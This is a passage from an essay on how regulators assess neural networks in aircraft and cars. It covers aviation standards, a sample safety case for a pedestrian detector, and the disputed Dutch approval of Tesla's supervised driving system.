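Aviation authorities accept proofs about conventional software as evidence of compliance. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests of individual functions. But DO-178C also requires developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do that for the weights of a neural network, because no individual weight implements a requirement.

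The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which examines the data, the training process and the behaviour of the trained model. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Formal methods are one way to meet the guidance's objectives on stability and robustness. In November 2025, EASA proposed rules based on this work.

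In a study published in 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, similar to those Collins contributed to the verification competition. The engineers could write down useful properties because each input was a sensor reading with a known meaning. The study is good evidence that a regulator can use a proof about a network, but much weaker evidence about vision systems, because the engineers didn't have to define what an image shows.

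The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems, which was still a draft in 2025. Like EASA's guidance, it doesn't set a separate maximum error rate for networks. The limits come from requirements for the whole aircraft, where a catastrophic failure must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. If designers can't show that a network is reliable enough, they have to design the rest of the aircraft so that the network's errors can't cause a catastrophe by themselves.

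Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and their makers will have to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, the makers must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. These articles mostly don't apply to cars and aircraft because the EU approves them under separate laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

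ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the exception in the table because it deals entirely with formal methods. It covers how to state and check properties such as local robustness, but it doesn't set the size of the input changes a network should withstand. A company could follow it and prove robustness to changes of 1/255 per colour value, and a safety assessor would still have to decide how much that proof contributes to the safety of a car.

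### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument in stages, from the safety requirements through the data and training to the tests and the finished system. At each stage, a diagram connects a claim to the evidence for it. SMIRK's numerical targets are part of this argument. The team also added a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. All the images came from a simulator, so the argument supports using SMIRK in simulation but not on a real road.

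A manufacturer of a real car could build a similar case. The top claim might be that, on country roads in daylight, the brake poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians or people in nearby vehicles. The sub-claims below cover missed pedestrians, and needless braking would require separate ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the pedestrians the car will meet | Counts of images by distance, clothing, posture and light, and a second check of the labels | Whether the list of conditions leaves out anything important |
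| The model misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 emergencies | Tests on new labelled images, staged emergencies, and proofs of local robustness | Whether the tests resemble real emergencies |
| The monitor catches 90% of those misses in time | Replays of images on which the model failed | Whether future failures will resemble the recorded ones |
| The car recognises when it has left its operating conditions | Drives into fog, dusk and built-up areas | Whether it will recognise conditions nobody tried |

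The stopping-distance proof also belongs in the case, because it shows that if the car detects the pedestrian in time, it will stop in time. This is the only deductive step in the argument about the pedestrian, and it still depends on measurements of the brakes.

With the figures in the table, the brake just meets the earlier limit of 1 failure in 10,000 emergencies. Now suppose that 1% of emergencies happen outside the intended conditions without the car recognising it, and that the model misses 1 pedestrian in 10 there with no help from the monitor. These cases add

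0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000 emergencies, which is ten times the whole limit. The evidence about the model and the monitor could be excellent and the top claim would still be false.

Confidence also drops as an argument combines more claims. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims and the doubts are independent, the assessor should be about 81% sure that all four are true. Depending on how the doubts are related, the figure can range from 80% to 95%. An assessor who accepts all four sub-claims still has to judge whether 1 failure in 10,000 emergencies is a reasonable risk. Test results can't settle that, because it depends on how much risk people should have to accept from a machine.

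### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system

In April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a Tesla system then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports. The system uses eight cameras and a neural network to steer, accelerate and brake, while the driver has to watch the road and remains legally responsible. It is therefore covered by UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance rather than the UN rules on unsupervised driving, and it breaks several of Regulation 171's rules. The RDW approved it under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules would make it.

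*Article 39*, Tesla's collection of evidence for regulators, makes an unconvincing claim about neural networks when it describes the company's network as "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The regulations conflicted with what Tesla wanted the car to do, and would have conflicted with a hand-written program that did the same things. The company requested exemptions so that the car could start manoeuvres by itself without telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel, start them even after a warning about inattention, corner harder than the rules allow, and sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected. A regulator can measure speed and cornering without knowing anything about the software.

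Tesla's evidence includes 793,000 miles driven by its engineers in eight European countries, without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with up to 3.8 collisions per million miles. American drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so the record would need to be twice as long to show that the system is no worse than they are. For deaths, the record is 0.3% of the necessary length. The comparison is rough because European roads differ from American ones and Tesla may count collisions differently.

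Tesla has far more data from North America, where it reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system on than in Teslas driven manually with the usual safety features. The company separates the results by type of road but says it can't control for weather, traffic or time of day across the whole fleet. This matters because drivers choose when to turn the system on. If crashes were twice as common in rain, half of all manual driving took place in rain, and drivers used the system only in dry weather, the system would appear to reduce crashes by a third even if it made no difference. Tesla describes the results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

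Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities and recorded the conditions for each. The system passed 99.7% of the tests at pedestrian crossings, and Tesla counted none of the failures as safety-critical. These tests come closest to the evidence a safety case for a pedestrian detector would need, although Tesla chose the routes and decided which failures were critical.

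Independent researchers first criticised the figures in Tesla's public safety report, which the company had sent to the RDW in 2024. They objected that Tesla counted only its own crashes in which airbags went off, but compared them with American statistics that include milder crashes, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). If airbags went off in one crash out of five, this alone would make a fleet of average cars look five times safer than it is. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older. The company told Swedish officials that its system could prevent 32,000 deaths, but as IBTimes UK's *Tesla's '7 Times Safer' FSD Claim Under Fire* explains, that calculation assumed that Teslas would replace even lorries and motorcycles.

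A second round of criticism concerned the European data. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's studies for a Reuters investigation, republished by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They concluded that the distance driven with the system in Europe was too short to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead compared substitutes for crashes, including hard braking, honking and how often drivers used their indicators. The researchers considered hard braking a reasonable but limited substitute, and honking and indicator use poor ones. They also objected to comparing Tesla's trained engineers with ordinary owners. All seven said the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

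The RDW replies that it did not rely on Tesla's figures alone. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment of more than 18 months, with more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The agency's experts also checked how Tesla had collected its data and reviewed the statistical analysis. The minister, Vincent Karremans, says in Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* that the approval was not based on Tesla's disputed statistics.

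This largely answers the first criticism, because the RDW had much better evidence than the safety report, but it is less convincing against the second. The RDW says it compared European test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas without it, which resembles the comparison the seven researchers rejected. Outsiders can't easily check how similar the two comparisons are or how much the RDW's mattered, because the RDW withholds some information as commercially sensitive. The correspondence that Reuters obtained adds to the doubt, because Tesla repeatedly tried to reduce the intensity of the examination and five regulation experts who read the correspondence raised concerns about the RDW's impartiality. The RDW says it assesses all manufacturers independently and that such contact is routine.

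By June, according to the RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At American rates, drivers would have had about 12 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. A record with no injuries would therefore be real evidence of safety, but it would show little about the risk of fatal crashes. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the RDW counts as a relevant incident.

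The record also reflects the drivers as much as the cameras, because if the network misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, there is no collision. The RDW's conclusion that the system is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" depends explicitly on strict monitoring of the driver, so the approval is not a finding that the network recognises pedestrians reliably. For the same reason, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, focused on how people behave with the system. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC doubts that anybody adequately assessed whether drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks and months. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, it asks the RDW to publish its evidence of a safety benefit.

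EU governments may vote on the system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. If governments reject the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would also end, according to TechCentral.ie, which cites the Danish road authority.

### Argument in place of proof

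The best reason to use safety cases is that no proof about Tesla's network could have settled the Dutch dispute. The critics wanted to know whether drivers use the system in easier conditions, whether hard braking predicts crashes, and whether people stop paying attention, none of which is a property of the network's weights. A safety case can include evidence about all three alongside any proof, and the manufacturer can revise it when new evidence arrives. The RDW, for instance, now requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year.

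Critics reply that the flexibility mostly benefits whoever writes the argument. The manufacturer usually chooses the acceptance criterion, collects the evidence and decides which doubts to mention. A gap in the argument is also harder to notice than a verifier's failure to complete a proof, because a weak argument can look as complete as a strong one. Nancy Leveson, a critic of Fetzer's article, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and suggests that they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

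A safety case can also fail when no neural network is involved. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found serious errors in it, and concluded that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and it failed to identify the fire hazard properly.

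Requiring proof instead would not solve this problem for cameras. Since nobody can write the full specification, manufacturers would have to prove something narrower, such as local robustness. A regulator could mistake that proof for evidence that the car detects pedestrians, and so still accept weak evidence of compliance. Where a specification exists, as for stopping distance or a controller's response to a given position, regulators have good reason to insist on proof, because an argument is a poor substitute for a proof that engineers can produce.

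For the remaining claims, regulators can make it much harder for a safety case to pass on weak evidence. *Assessing a Safety Case*, an engineering paper from 2026, proposes evaluating each claim against its own evidence, which would have separated Tesla's claim about hard braking from its claim about deaths. A regulator can also set the measure and the amount of driving before the manufacturer collects any data, and let outside researchers examine the results. Under such a rule, 793,000 miles without a collision could have supported a claim about how the system handled the roads it drove on with trained drivers, but Tesla would have needed hundreds of millions of miles, or another well-tested argument, before claiming that the system saves lives.
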